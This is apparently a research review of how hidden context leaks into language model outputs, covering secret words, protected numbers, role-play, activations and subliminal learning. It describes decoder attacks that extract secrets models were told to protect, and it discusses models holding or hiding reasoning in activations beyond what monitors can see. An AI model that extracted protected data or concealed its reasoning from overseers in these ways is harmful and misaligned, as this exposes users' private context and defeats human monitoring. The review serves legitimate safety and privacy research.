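In *Does Liking Yellow Imply Driving a School Bus?*, Gonen, Blevins and colleagues (2024) gave language models short prompts such as "He likes yellow. He works as a". GPT-4o continued this one with "school bus driver". When the man liked koalas, GPT-4o gave his favourite food as eucalyptus leaves. Gonen and colleagues use the term semantic leakage for cases where a word in the prompt influences the meaning of later text it should have no connection with.

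Researchers ran each of 109 prompts with and without an unrelated concept, then checked which completion was closer in meaning to that concept. The Leak-Rate is the share of pairs in which the completion written with the concept was closer, with ties counting as half. If the concept had no influence, the rate would be 50%. On one of three similarity measures, the 13 models scored between 67% and 78%. Llama models trained to follow instructions generally leaked more than the base versions, perhaps because that training favours specific answers over generic ones. Leakage also appeared in longer texts. When asked for a recipe to use with a blue pan, GPT-4o suggested blueberry pancakes.

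A model might have a reason to connect a man's job with his favourite colour, since both are facts about the same man. Chen, West and Gonen (2026), in *Guilt by Association*, removed that reason by giving the two facts to different people, as in "Henry likes koalas. Michael's favorite food is". All nine of their models still leaked, and four leaked more than when both sentences were about one person. Even a concept in the background could have an effect. Models described someone walking down the street as female 14% of the time, compared with 35% when the person walked past a cosmetics store or something else with feminine associations.

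A stronger defence of the models is that they learned to predict text, and in a text of two sentences the second is usually related to the first. A writer who mentions koalas probably has a reason to, so the koalas may help predict the next word even if they are irrelevant to Michael's diet. This defence fails if the prompt explicitly tells the model to keep the concept out of its writing.

### Stories written around a secret

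In *Can You Keep a Secret?*, Holtzman and West (2026) asked models to write a short story after a system prompt gave them a secret word, such as "violin" or "patience", and told them not to mention it or hint at it. None of the stories contained the secret word. The same model, without the secret, then read two stories written with different secrets and had to pick the one that went with a given word. Guessing would be right 50% of the time. Holtzman and West showed each pair in both orders because some models tended to pick whichever story came first.

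In a separate test, the reader saw one story and had up to 20 guesses at the exact word.

| Model | Right story picked, writer told not to reveal the word | Right story picked, writer told to actively hide it | Exact word guessed, writer told not to reveal it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 79% | 27% | 8 of 30 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 78% | 25% | 14 of 30 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 78% | 48% | 13 of 30 |
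| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 70% | 26% | 8 of 30 |
| Grok 4 | 64% | 30% | 1 of 30 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 45% | 21% | 0 of 30 |
| GPT-5.4 | 42% | 9% | 1 of 30 |

Many of the leaks are obvious. When the secret word was "lighthouse", Opus wrote about an old man who climbs a spiral staircase every evening to polish a great lens. When it was "violin", Sonnet described a slender stringed instrument and a bow.

Holtzman and West's significance tests overstate the certainty of their conclusion that all seven models leak, which counts scores of 42% and 45% as leaks in reverse. The tests treat each model's 420 comparisons as independent, but all of them come from pairing the same 15 stories. Even if the secrets had no effect, a model's score would typically fall within about 8 points of 50%. The scores in the high seventies are far outside that range, but Gemini's 45% and GPT-5.4's 42% are not. But GPT-5.4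 also scored 41% and 33% on two other sets of words, so its reversal may be real.

The reversal is much clearer when the prompt tells the model to avoid any theme or image associated with the word. With "patience" as the secret, Opus wrote about a man who smashes a plate and drives off at over ninety miles an hour. A reader looking for patience finds more of it in almost any other story and picks the wrong one. GPT-5.4 was right only 9% of the time, so reversing its answers would make them right 91% of the time. But this requires knowing that the writer had this instruction and having a list of candidate words. Without candidates, the instruction hid the word well, reducing exact guesses from 45 in 210 to 2 in 210.

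Sonnet's stories show how avoiding a word can reveal it. When told to hide the secret word, Sonnet set 10 or 11 of its 15 stories in a lighthouse, for secrets as unrelated as "copper" and "entropy". When the secret was "lighthouse", it wrote about a hospital waiting room. A reader of the whole set could identify that secret by noticing that its story had no lighthouse.

Leakage seems to increase gradually with model size rather than start at a threshold. Scores did jump between some sizes. Llama models with 3 and 8 billion parameters scored at chance, while one with 70 billion scored 84%. Gemma 3 rose from 59% at 4 billion parameters to 83–84% at 12 and 27 billion. Holtzman and West suggest that larger models make better use of the system prompt and write more varied stories. But each model normally read its own stories, so the small ones may have leaked without recognising the signs. Gonen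 and colleagues had already found a Leak-Rate of 78% in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. In *Scaling Down Semantic Leakage*, Smilga (2025) tested Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters and found that smaller ones tended to leak less, with exceptions.

Short jokes did not leak the secret. Scores ranged from 46% to 55%, because several models told a stock joke whatever the secret was. Opus told one about scientists not trusting atoms for 11 of the 15 secrets, and one about a librarian for the other four. *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity* (West and Potts, 2025) similarly found that models trained to be helpful and safe are bad at producing unpredictable output. A reader who had seen hundreds of these jokes might still learn that certain secrets make the librarian joke more likely. The readers in this study had seen none, so the result rules out only leaks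 that are recognisable without practice.

Holtzman and West also tried to divert the leak by telling the model to avoid thinking about the secret and focus on a decoy word, which it was also not to mention. This worked almost completely for Llama 4. Readers matched the real secret to its story 51% of the time and the decoy 71% of the time. DeepSeek and Opus leaked less of the secret and some of the decoy, while Sonnet's results barely changed.

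Readers also tried to name the exact word in 75 of these stories. They found the secret in 12 and the decoy in 9, but never both in the same story. Holtzman and West infer that a model writes towards one concept at a time. But with numbers this small, there would be no overlap about one time in five even if the two kinds of leak were unrelated. It is safer to conclude that a model's focus affects which word leaks.

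### Numbers that go missing

Fairoze and colleagues did give their reader practice. In *Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models*, they describe an attack as a game. A challenger puts a secret into a model's context. The attacker sends harmless prompts, reads the replies and guesses some fact about the secret, such as whether its first digit is 7. The attacker sees only text. Before the game, however, the attacker can query the same public model with secrets of their own choosing and learn which replies tend to go with which secret. The best strategy is then to choose the value b that maximises

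P(r₁ | p₁, b) × P(r₂ | p₂, b) × …

where the p's are the prompts and the r's the replies. One reply may carry only a faint hint, but the product combines the hints from all of them.

Fairoze and colleagues estimated these probabilities by training decoders, mostly small language models fine-tuned to predict each digit of the secret from a reply. They tested eight commercial models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, giving each a random number and an instruction never to reveal it. All eight refused every direct request for the number. The harmless prompts included requests for a list of random numbers, a recipe and a trivia quiz.

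With two-digit secrets, the best combination of prompt and decoder recovered every test secret from Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. With four-digit secrets, where a random guess has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being right, it recovered 82% from Opus and 44% from Gemini. The Opus figure required a step-by-step attack. After decoding the first digit, the attacker asked for random four-digit numbers beginning with that digit, decoded the second digit from the reply, and so on. Without this attack, recovery from Opus was 44%. Collecting the training replies for it would cost about $5,000, but the decoder would then work on anyone using the same model. For two of the eight models, GPT-5.4 nano and Grok 4.1 Fast, the decoders did no better than chance on four-digit secrets.

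Fairoze and colleagues attribute the leak to suppression, a model's systematic avoidance of the value it has to protect. Suppose a model has to protect the number 37 and, when asked for random numbers from 00 to 99, never produces 37 but picks all the others equally often. The first 100 picks reveal little, because about 36 of the 99 other numbers will also be missing. After 500 picks, on average fewer than one of them is still missing. After 1,000, the chance that any of them is missing is about 1 in 260, so the one absent number is almost certainly the secret. Collecting 1,000 picks takes 40 replies at 25 numbers per reply.

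Real models neither pick evenly nor avoid the secret entirely. West and Potts found that aligned models produce 7 too often when asked for random numbers, so a decoder has to learn each model's habits before it can tell which absences are unusual. Fairoze and colleagues measure avoidance as

suppression = 1 − P(secret) / P(uniform)

where P(secret) is how often the protected number appears among the numbers the model produces and P(uniform) is how often it would appear by chance. Opus scored 0.63, which means that the secret appeared about once in 270 numbers instead of once in 100.

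Across the eight models, those that suppressed their secret more also leaked it more, with a rank correlation of 0.95 (1 would mean identical rankings). Most of this correlation comes from the gap between models that do both and models that do neither. Among the three leaky models that Fairoze and colleagues compared separately, the correlation was 0.5, which is no evidence of a relationship with only three data points. Opus suppressed its secret slightly less than GPT-5.4 but leaked more.

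A different experiment supports suppression more directly. Fairoze and colleagues added other numbers of the same length to the context without telling the model to protect them. The decoder could recover the protected number from four of the six models tested, but it recovered the other numbers no better than chance in all six. A number was therefore detectable only when the model had been told to protect it.

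The results for personal information were weaker. Fairoze and colleagues gave Opus randomly selected facts about one fictional user and had it write routine texts such as work emails. A decoder then judged from the text whether a particular fact had been in the context. The decoder's advantage, the rate of correct detections minus the rate of false alarms, was 0.319, compared with 0.058 for a language model that looked for explicit mentions.

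That comparison makes the decoder look better than it is, because the decoder raised false alarms about 32% of the time. At the other method's false-alarm rate of 2.4%, the decoder detected 14% of the facts that were present, while the other method detected 8%. The decoder still sometimes detected a fact that the text never mentioned. For example, from an email about productivity at work, it inferred that the context mentioned the user reading two books on adoption.

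Task-irrelevant context is a practical concern for assistants that store memories about their users. *PersistBench* (2026) calls it cross-domain leakage when a memory from one area of life, such as health, inappropriately influences an answer about another. *Context Inference Attacks Without Jailbreaks* reports inferring hidden context from answers to harmless questions, with up to 80% success on models that handle images and text.

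### Where a secret can tip a choice

The two main studies' findings seem to conflict on which tasks are risky. Holtzman and West found leaks in open-ended stories, while Fairoze and colleagues found them mainly in requests for numbers. With two-digit secrets, the open-ended prompts Fairoze and colleagues used leaked almost nothing.

Holtzman and West offer an explanation that could cover both, which is that a secret shows wherever the output leaves a free choice that the secret can influence. A story requires many choices between about equally probable options, such as whether to set it in an office or an orchestra. The secret "violin" can make the orchestra more likely, but 37 has no bearing on the setting. 37 can instead affect which number comes next in a list of random numbers, where "violin" has no effect.

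The short jokes fit, because a model that nearly always tells the same joke has no real choice to make. The essays fit less well. Holtzman and West let models choose their own topic for a five-paragraph essay, but only Llama 4 leaked (71%). The other four models scored between 45% and 53%. Holtzman and West attribute this to the rigid structure of the form, but the topic was still free. Perhaps most models have stock essay topics as well as stock jokes. Leakage would then depend on how evenly balanced the model's options are, rather than on how much freedom the instructions allow.

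Fairoze and colleagues sent 178 prompts from real users to six models that were keeping a single digit secret, and deleted every digit from the replies before decoding them. From Opus's replies, a decoder identified the secret 61% of the time, against 10% for guessing. For GPT-5.4, the length of the replies was the best clue. A digit has no obvious theme, so it can affect choices in a reply that are unrelated to its meaning. This task is much easier than recovering an unfamiliar word, because there were only ten possible secrets and the decoder was trained on all of them.

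Some of the disagreement between the studies therefore comes from their readers. Holtzman and West's reader had no training examples and could find only connections that make sense, such as the one between a bow and a violin, while a trained decoder can also learn connections that don't. The failure to find leaks in short jokes and most essays may be due as much to the reader as to the text.

For the by-product view, this means that unneeded context can be harmless in one task but still influence another. A secret word can leave no recognisable trace in a model's joke yet determine the setting of its story, so testing one kind of output is not enough to show that unneeded context has no effect.

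### When firmer instructions backfire

The studies also seem to disagree about whether telling a model to keep a secret helps. It usually did in Holtzman and West's stories. Without that instruction, readers matched the secret word to the right story 97–100% of the time for four of the five models tested. The instruction reduced this by 20–27 points for Llama 4, DeepSeek and Sonnet, and from 99% to 42% for GPT-5.4. For Opus, the rate was 78% either way.

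In the number experiments, firmer instructions to protect the number usually let the decoder recover more of it. With Opus, the decoder got 64% of digits right under a long data-protection policy, 43% under the standard instruction, and 5% under "Keep it private", which is below the 10% expected from guessing. GPT-5.4 showed the same pattern. With Gemini 3.1 Pro, the decoder got 66–71% right whatever the wording. These figures rest on ten test secrets. The decoder was also trained only with the standard instruction, so a low score could also mean that the signal had changed into a form it did not recognise.

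The results are compatible if an instruction pushes the output away from the secret. A story starts out leaning towards the word, so a mild push brings it closer to neutral, while a strong one sends it past neutral and produces the angry man in the "patience" story. Random numbers have no such lean, as the unprotected numbers in the context showed, so any push creates a gap where there was none. An instruction of intermediate strength may leave a story neutral, but its wording would probably differ for each model and secret.

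### Characters who know too much

In role-play, unneeded context can affect much more than a balanced choice. In *The Curse of Knowledge in Role-Playing Language Models*, Zhang (2026) had models speak as characters in short scenes. The prompt included a fact, such as where something was hidden, that the character could not know because the people discussing it were out of earshot or spoke a language the character did not understand. A companion then asked the character about the conversation.

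Each scene had two versions that differed only in the hidden fact, such as "a mirror in the warehouse" in one and a different object and place in the other. Zhang counted how often replies named their own version's fact and subtracted how often they named the other version's. Lucky guesses cancel out, because a character who always guesses "warehouse" is right in one version and wrong in the other. Since only the hidden fact differs, the remainder must be its effect.

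Across 11 open models, this net figure was 67 percentage points for speech in an unknown language and 72 points for speech out of earshot. The models mostly understood the scenes. When Zhang asked them separately what the character could perceive, ten of the 11 answered correctly for at least 87% of the foreign-language scenes, and the leak was just as large (68 points) in the scenes that models got right. In a test of four models, changing the hidden fact also shifted where characters chose to search by 49 to 63 points.

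Five of six commercial models, most of them newer than those in the other two studies, rarely made this mistake. The exception was Claude Sonnet 5.5, whose leak in the foreign-language scenes fell from 26 points to 3 when it reasoned at greater length. But whether a model leaked could depend on details of the prompt. Gemma-4-31B's leak rose from 0 to 62 points when Zhang changed only the layout of the scene description, and Gemini 3.1 Pro's rose from 0 to 21 with several such changes at once. Removing the inaccessible facts from the prompt stopped the leak in all the open models.

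These scenes test irrelevance less cleanly than the secret words do, because the companion is usually asking for the fact that the character lacks. A correct reply does not depend on that fact, but a model that fails to account for what the character doesn't know can use it to answer the companion. Zhang suggests that models have learned this from fiction, which often tells readers what the characters do not know. Models leaked nearly as much when asked to write the line as the scene's author, which fits that explanation.

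### What happens inside the model

All these experiments change the context and measure the text, or at most the next-word probabilities. They show that the context has an effect, but not how that effect passes through the activations. Holtzman and West propose that a model has to attend to a secret to avoid it, and that this attention lets the secret influence other choices. The decoy results fit this explanation, but nobody examined the models' attention.

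Ramnauth and Scassellati (2026) examined a model's activations in *The Attentional White Bear Effect in Transformer Language Models*. For example, they told Llama-3.1-8B to describe an arctic environment without mentioning white bears. Probes could detect the forbidden concept in the activations much better than when the prompt left it out. Some of this is trivial, since the prompt contains the words, but the effect remained when the prompt described the animal without naming it. The model never used the forbidden words, but its text was slightly closer in meaning to them than text written without the instruction.

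On average, the model paid less attention to words when it was forbidden to use them than when it was told to include them, although a few attention heads, the separate units that carry out attention, did the reverse. Ramnauth and Scassellati say their evidence is correlational and does not show that the readable concept caused the drift in the text.

A more specific mechanism may explain why models suppress numbers. *Don't Think of the White Bear* (2025) points to an attention head in GPT-2 Small that lowers the probability of certain words already in the context. A similar component could make a larger model omit a protected number from a random list. To test either mechanism, researchers would have to remove the secret from the activations, or switch off the component, and check whether the story or the list changes. These studies did not run such tests for secrets.

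## Can a model hold unrelated content on purpose and use it later?

When a secret influences the setting of a story a model writes, it gets into the text because the model fails to contain it. Hiding reasoning in activations would take much more control. A model would have to write content into its activations that the current text doesn't call for, keep it there while producing other text, and read it back when it became useful. Researchers have tested these abilities one at a time, nearly always by asking the model to demonstrate them. So "on purpose" here means only that the activations change when an instruction or a reward calls for it.

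### Copying a sentence while thinking about aquariums

In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2025) asked nine Claude models to copy a sentence while thinking about an unrelated word, such as "aquariums". A second version of the prompt told them not to think about that word. The models were supposed to write the same sentence in both cases, so Lindsey looked for the difference in their activations.

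This required a direction in activation space that stands for aquariums. To find one, Lindsey asked the model to talk about aquariums, recorded the residual stream just before the reply, and subtracted the average of the same recording for many other words. The result is a concept vector, v. For each token of the copied sentence, Lindsey then compared the activation h with v by cosine similarity:

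cos(h, v) = (h · v) / (‖h‖ ‖v‖)

The value is 1 if the two point the same way and 0 if they are perpendicular. For two random directions in a space of 4,096 dimensions, it is typically within about 0.016 of zero, so even a small value can be meaningful. But activations aren't random, so Lindsey also measured their similarity to the vectors of unrelated words as a baseline.

In every model, the activations were closer to the concept vector under "think" than under "don't think". When the model was told not to think about a word, its activations were still closer to that word's vector than at baseline. In Opus 4.1, promising a reward for thinking about the word worked about as well as a direct instruction. Prompts that only mentioned the word in a positive or negative phrase produced a much smaller gap or none.

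In Opus 4 and 4.1, the trace had faded to the baseline by the final layer, where the model picks its next token, so it had practically no effect on the text. In some other models, it lasted through the final layer, as if the model were about to output the word.

Anthropic ran a similar test with the J-lens, which lists the words an activation makes the model more likely to say. They asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to concentrate on citrus fruits while copying a sentence about an old painting that hung crookedly on a wall. Partway through the word "crookedly", the J-lens listed "orange" along with words for the mental act, such as "thinking" and "imagery". In the last few layers, the list switched to "edly", the rest of the word.

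In a harder version, the model had to work out 3² − 2 while copying the same sentence. The J-lens showed "nine" and then, at deeper layers, "seven". Neither number appears in the prompt or the copied sentence, so the model was calculating them.

The model's control was far from perfect. When the researchers told it to avoid a thought, the J-lens showed the thought less often than when they asked for it, but much more often than when they never mentioned it. The words "damn" and "failure" also appeared frequently when the model was told to avoid a thought. In the J-lens tests, unlike Lindsey's, merely mentioning a concept could bring it up almost as strongly as an instruction to focus on it. The citrus fruit result is therefore weak evidence that the model was following an instruction. The arithmetic result is better evidence, because mentioning a sum doesn't by itself require the model to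 solve it.

These experiments show more clearly that a model can write unrelated content into its activations than that it can keep it there. The instruction stays in the prompt, and every later position can attend to it through the key–value cache, so a model could rebuild "orange" at each token without holding it. The same appears true of the arithmetic, because "seven" replaced "nine" within the layers of a single position, which suggests that the model was computing the answer there instead of retrieving a stored one.

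### Open models, old and new

Lindsey tested only Claude, whose weights are not public. In 2026, several researchers repeated the experiment on open models and found the same basic effect.

One replication covered 14 models from the Qwen3, Gemma 3 and Tulu 3 families, with 0.3 to 235 billion parameters. All of them, even the smallest, represented the word more strongly when told to think about it, and the gap showed no clear trend with model size. The replicators therefore doubted that the effect involves any awareness of the model's own states. They preferred a simpler explanation, which Lindsey had also suggested, that the instruction tags the word as worth attending to and attention heads then bring it in wherever they have spare capacity.

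Another replication, using Gemma 3 27B and 50 concepts each paired with 50 sentences, shows that keeping a thought out of the text can be hard. When told to think about the concept while copying a sentence, the model failed to copy it exactly in 712 of 2,500 attempts, mostly because it worked the concept in. When told not to think about the concept, it failed only four times, always because the sentence contained the forbidden word. Told to copy a sentence about fresh bread baking in an oven without thinking about bread, the model wrote about "warm material" in a "heated compartment".

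In the attempts where the copy was exact, the concept was strongest after words such as "the" and "of", where it could have come next. For example, "blood" could follow "They watched the" but not "They watched the sunset". Part of what the test measures may therefore be a next word that the model gives some probability but doesn't output, which is quite different from a private line of thought.

Measured by cosine similarity, the effect was small compared with the ordinary variation among unrelated words. But a natural language autoencoder, which describes activations in sentences, separated the conditions almost completely. A language model rated how clearly each description referred to the concept, from 0 to 100. The average rating was 54 when the prompt said to think about the concept, 1.2 when it said not to, and 0.04 when it never mentioned the concept.

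The broadest test, of 25 open models, asked for finer control:

- Most models could adjust the strength of the concept when told to think about it at a given intensity out of four.
- They could also raise it in a particular part of the sentence, most reliably at the end.
- None could place it at a layer named in the prompt.

The researchers also replaced the copying with a maths problem that required differentiating and factorising a polynomial. The concept stayed elevated in the model's activations, and thinking about it did not measurably reduce the share of correct answers. The maths problem is a better test than copying of whether a model can hold unrelated content during another task, because it is harder.

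The overall score combines six measures and runs from 0 (chance) to 1 (full control). The models scored between 0.06 and 0.54, and more advanced models did not do better. Llama 3.1 8B, one of the oldest and smallest, scored highest, while OpenAI's open models GPT-OSS 20B and 120B, set to a low level of reasoning, scored lowest. In the open model OLMo, the score rose to about 0.38 during pretraining and then levelled off, although no part of that training seems to have been meant to teach control over activations.

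The ranking is weak evidence that newer models are losing this ability. The score is a geometric mean, so one low measure can pull down the score of a model that does well on the others. Newer models may also just respond differently to a strange request.

### Control, or a stored instruction?

A critic of the 25-model test objected that it may not measure control over activations. To follow the instruction, a model has to represent it. When told to think about bread at strength 3 towards the end of a sentence, the model may store something like "side topic: bread; strength: 3; where: end". The concept vector for bread would match that stored instruction as well as any thought about bread. Similarly, a model told not to think about bread may store "avoid bread" in a different direction, where the measurement misses it.

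The researchers replied that they saw no sharp difference between the two. They argued that if different instructions reliably produce different activations, the model has some ability to change them on request. They agreed that this ability may be limited to a few settings, perhaps "think" and "think hard", and may not let the model set a concept to any level. A stricter test would require the model to use the ability during another task, but they regarded that as a question about what models tend to do rather than what they can do.

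The critic's distinction does matter for hidden reasoning. Holding the word "bread" in its activations gives the model nothing it couldn't get by rereading the prompt. Reasoning is worth hiding only if it produces something new. Of these examples, only the arithmetic clearly does, and the model never had to use the seven.

### Reading back a planted concept

Reading back is easier to test if the researchers supply the content. Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Introspection*, planted concepts in the key–value cache of Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, an open model with 64 layers. The procedure has four steps:

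1. Add a concept vector to layers 21–42 while the model processes the first user message and a fixed reply.
2. Remove the vector. The cache still holds the altered keys and values for those positions.
3. Add a second message that asks whether the model detects an injected thought, and start its answer with "The answer is".
4. Measure the probability that the next word is "yes".

The conversation contains the same words with and without the planted concept, and the vector is no longer active when the question arrives, so any change in the answer must have come through the cache.

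With a plain question, planting a concept hardly changed the probability of "yes". Averaged over nine concepts, it was 0.2% without a planted concept and 0.3% with one. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues then added a text explaining how a transformer can access its earlier states, along with the abstract of Lindsey's paper. The probability of "yes" rose to 39.9% with a planted concept, but only to 0.8% without one.

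*Small Models Can Introspect, Too*, an earlier write-up of the experiment, gives figures for the concept "cat" under four prompts:

| What the prompt added | "Yes" with nothing planted | "Yes" with "cat" planted |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.15% | 0.52% |
| The explanation | 0.76% | 53.1% |
| The explanation, with the wrong location for the injection | 3.3% | 22.3% |
| Meaningless filler of the same length | 0.02% | 4.2% |

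The explanation evidently did more than lengthen the prompt, but it wasn't essential. When the researchers asked more vaguely whether some concept seemed "particularly salient", the model did best with the filler text, reaching 84% accuracy, where guessing would score 50%. Results differed in other models. In Llama-3.3-70B, the explanation raised the false positive rate to 97%, which left the model less accurate than it was without any help.

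Identifying a planted concept is more useful than just detecting that something was planted. To test whether the model could do this, the researchers gave it a numbered list of the nine concepts, shuffled between trials, and asked for the number of the planted one. They used the logit lens to read its choice at an intermediate layer, because the signal dropped sharply in the last few layers. Then they calculated the mutual information between the planted concept and the chosen one. Perfect identification would score log₂ 9, or 3.17 bits.

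The plain prompt gave 0.61 bits, and the explanation raised this to 1.05, roughly like narrowing nine candidates down to four. The best result, 1.66 bits or about three candidates left, came from a prompt that used poetic language about echoes and included a text on the history of introspection in human psychology.

These averages combine very different results for different concepts. With the explanation, the model identified "programming" 99.7% of the time and "truth" 95.6%, though it also chose those two for most of the other concepts. It almost never identified "cats", even under a prompt where planting that concept could push "yes" above 50%.

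### Detection or disturbance?

A large change to a model's activations might make "yes" more likely for reasons unrelated to detection. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues checked for this with questions unrelated to injected thoughts. Injecting a concept changed the probability of "yes" by less than 0.2 percentage points on questions with an obvious answer, such as whether humans can breathe underwater without equipment, but by up to 25.8 points on questions that often confuse the model, such as whether snakes have eyelids. On the detection questions, random noise of the same size as the concept vectors raised the probability of "yes" by 0.24 points on average, compared with 21.1 for real concepts.

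*Introspection or entropy?*, a sceptical study of 14 open models, argues that measuring in probabilities makes such controls look better than they are. Suppose an injection raises the logit of "yes" by 4 relative to "no". If the gap started at −2, the probability of "yes" rises from 12% to 88%. If it started at −10, the probability rises only from 0.005% to 0.25%. Measured in logits, injections moved detection questions and factual ones by about the same amount on average, although individual models differed a lot in both directions. Injection generally pushed the gap between "yes" and "no" towards zero, making models less confident of "no" where they had favoured it and less confident of "yes" on questions such as whether the Earth is round.

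The disturbance the sceptic points to could explain part of the "cat" result but probably not all of it. With the explanation in the prompt, planting "cat" raised "yes" by about 5 logits on the detection question and about 1.6 on the factual questions, where the average went from 0.001% to 0.005%. The 1.6 is a rough estimate from rounded averages, but it suggests that "yes" did rise on the factual questions, and rose about three times as much on the detection question.

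The sceptical study also planted one concept, such as "oceans", and asked about another, such as "masquerades". None of the 14 models said "yes" significantly more often when the question named the planted concept. This is strong evidence that a "yes" doesn't reflect knowledge of the particular concept. When a model does name the right concept, the study's explanation is that the vector, which was still active during the answer in these tests, directly promoted the word.

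That explanation doesn't account for the cache experiment's list of nine. The vector was gone by then, and making the word "truth" more likely doesn't help a model pick the right digit from a shuffled list. Some information about the concept must have survived in the cache and affected the choice. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues claim only this, and they accept that the planted pattern may persist until later processing uses it, without the model monitoring its own states in any richer sense.

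Much of this dispute is about whether the word "introspection" is justified. Hidden reasoning doesn't depend on the answer, because a model can store a result and use it later without being aware of having done so. For some concepts, later positions can read content from the cache that is not in the text, which is what matters for hidden reasoning.

Lindsey found a related effect in Claude without asking about injected thoughts. He inserted an out-of-place word, "bread", into the model's response and then asked whether it had meant to say it. The model normally called the word an accident. When Lindsey added the "bread" vector to the activations before that word, the model more often said it had meant to say it. Its answer apparently depended on its earlier activations.

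In all these cases, though, researchers chose the content and how strongly to write it into the activations. Content that a model writes for itself may be much weaker.

### Harder problems without written steps

How much a model could hide also depends on how much it can work out without writing anything down. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute reports that recent models solve harder problems without visible reasoning. According to the institute's figures, as given in 凤凰网科技's Chinese news report *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), without written working OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved maths problems that would take a strong competition student an estimated 40 minutes, while the limit for earlier models was about 6 minutes.

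This ability will probably keep growing. The OpenAI study *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Wang, Low and colleagues, 2026) found that models get better at reasoning without visible text as they get better at predicting text in pretraining, and that some changes in architecture also improve this reasoning. Developers pursue better prediction anyway, so they would improve silent reasoning without trying to.

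Solving a problem silently is different from hiding the solution, because a model that answers at once doesn't have to keep its working through unrelated text and retrieve it afterwards. But a problem as simple as 3² − 2 no longer seems a fair guide to how much a model could compute without showing its work.

### All three at once

Ordinary models can write unrelated content into their activations on request, and some can read back content that researchers planted there. It is less certain that models can keep such content for later, because in the copying tests they could always reread the instruction.

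Rhyming comes closest to all three without an instruction to plan. Anthropic found that when Claude writes a couplet, it picks the rhyming word in advance. After a first line ending in "night", the J-lens showed "fight" before the model had written any of the second line, which came out as "Prepared to face the coming fight." When the researchers swapped "fight" for "light" in the activations, the line ended in "morning light". The model held the word in its activations while it wrote several others, then used it.

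However, the rhyme is part of the line, so it isn't unrelated content. It influences the words before it and appears in the text moments later. The researchers also made the swap at every position, so the result doesn't show whether the model kept its plan or formed it again at each word. Shirokov and Nachevsky's Llama model did hold unrelated content, carrying algebra during small talk, but only after they trained it to do so, and an outside network read the algebra.

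None of these studies shows an unprompted model storing a result that its text doesn't need and using it later. In a direct test, experimenters would have a model work something out silently, and then they would remove the original problem from the cache. They would let the model write about something else before asking it a question that depends on the result. If the model could answer, it must have kept the result, because it could no longer recompute it from the problem. To show that a model does this unprompted, the experimenters would also have to run the test without asking it to work anything out.

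## Do hidden traces pass from one model to another?

Models increasingly read or train on text written by other models. A model's activations contain information that it doesn't write down, and a trace of that information could reach a second model through the text without anyone noticing. The trace might affect the second model during training, as its weights change to imitate the text, or after training, when it reads the text as input. In some newer systems, one model's internal states are passed directly to another instead of being converted to text.

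### A taste for wolves, passed on in numbers

Cloud, Le and colleagues described the best-known example in *Subliminal Learning* (July 2025). They started with two copies of one language model, a teacher and a student. They told the teacher in its system prompt that it loved a certain animal, such as owls, and had it continue lists of random-looking numbers. They discarded every reply that contained anything except numbers and fine-tuned the student on the rest. The student never saw the system prompt, but it then named the teacher's animal more often when asked for its favourite.

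Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, repeated the experiment with Qwen2.5-7B. The original model mentioned wolves in 8.9% of its answers. After training on 10,000 number lists from a teacher with a wolf prompt, the student mentioned them in up to 50.4%. The rate depended heavily on the system prompt. Every training example had included Qwen's default system prompt, which identifies the model as Qwen. The same student mentioned wolves in 19.9% of its answers when the test prompt identified it as ChatGPT instead, and in 12.9% when the system prompt was empty.

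Training on numbers does not create such a preference by itself. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026), control students trained on numbers from an unbiased model did not acquire it. A few particular numbers do not explain the effect in every model either. When Cloud and colleagues shuffled the teacher's numbers across its replies, keeping the numbers but destroying their order, transfer in GPT-4.1 nano dropped sharply. Tang and colleagues drew numbers at random, preserving only how often the teacher started a reply with each one. This kept 40–92% of the transfer in small Pythia models and 5–36% in OLMo models.

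Cloud and colleagues found no transfer when the teacher and student came from different base models. They also proved a theorem that suggests why.

### Why a shared starting point helps

The theorem concerns a single small training step. The idea is easiest to see when the student minimises the squared difference between its outputs and the teacher's. Suppose both models start with the same weights, and the teacher acquires its trait through a small change Δ to those weights. Let J be the table of how sensitive each output is to each weight. The teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by about JΔ. One step of gradient descent with step size η changes the student's weights by

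ηJᵀJΔ

To check whether this moves the student in the teacher's direction, take its inner product with Δ:

Δ · ηJᵀJΔ = η‖JΔ‖²

A squared length cannot be negative, so the step never points away from the teacher's change. The squared length is zero only if that change has no effect on the outputs the student is imitating. The argument does not depend on what the inputs are about, so they can be lists of numbers or pure noise.

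The argument requires the student and teacher to share a starting point. Otherwise, the student's sensitivities would differ from the teacher's, and the gap between their outputs would include many differences unrelated to the trait. Even with a shared starting point, the theorem does not establish how far the student moves, or whether that is far enough to change its behaviour.

### Digits learned from noise

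Chauhan and Shah (2026), in *Covert Trait Propagation Is Representation Alignment*, looked for the channel in a network small enough to analyse in detail. The network had ten outputs for recognising handwritten digits and three spare outputs with no assigned meaning. The teacher learned from labelled digits, using only the ten digit outputs. The student started from the same random weights as the teacher and learned to match the teacher's three spare outputs on images of random noise. Although the student's digit outputs had never been trained, it then classified real digits with 54.3% accuracy, compared with 10% for guessing.

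This works because all 13 outputs depend on the same earlier layers. Training changed those layers in the teacher, and the student had to change its own in a similar way to match the teacher's spare outputs. The student's digit outputs could use the changed layers because they still resembled the teacher's, as both models had started with the same weights. In a separate set of runs, freezing the student's first layer cut its accuracy from 42.3% to 15.2%, while freezing the last layer cut it only to 38.2%.

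The amount of information in the spare outputs did not determine whether the student learned. When Chauhan and Shah trained the teacher with larger steps, its weights moved further from their starting point. At one setting, the teacher still classified 94.8% of digits correctly and its spare outputs held about 1.8 bits of information about the digit, but the student classified only 10.4% correctly.

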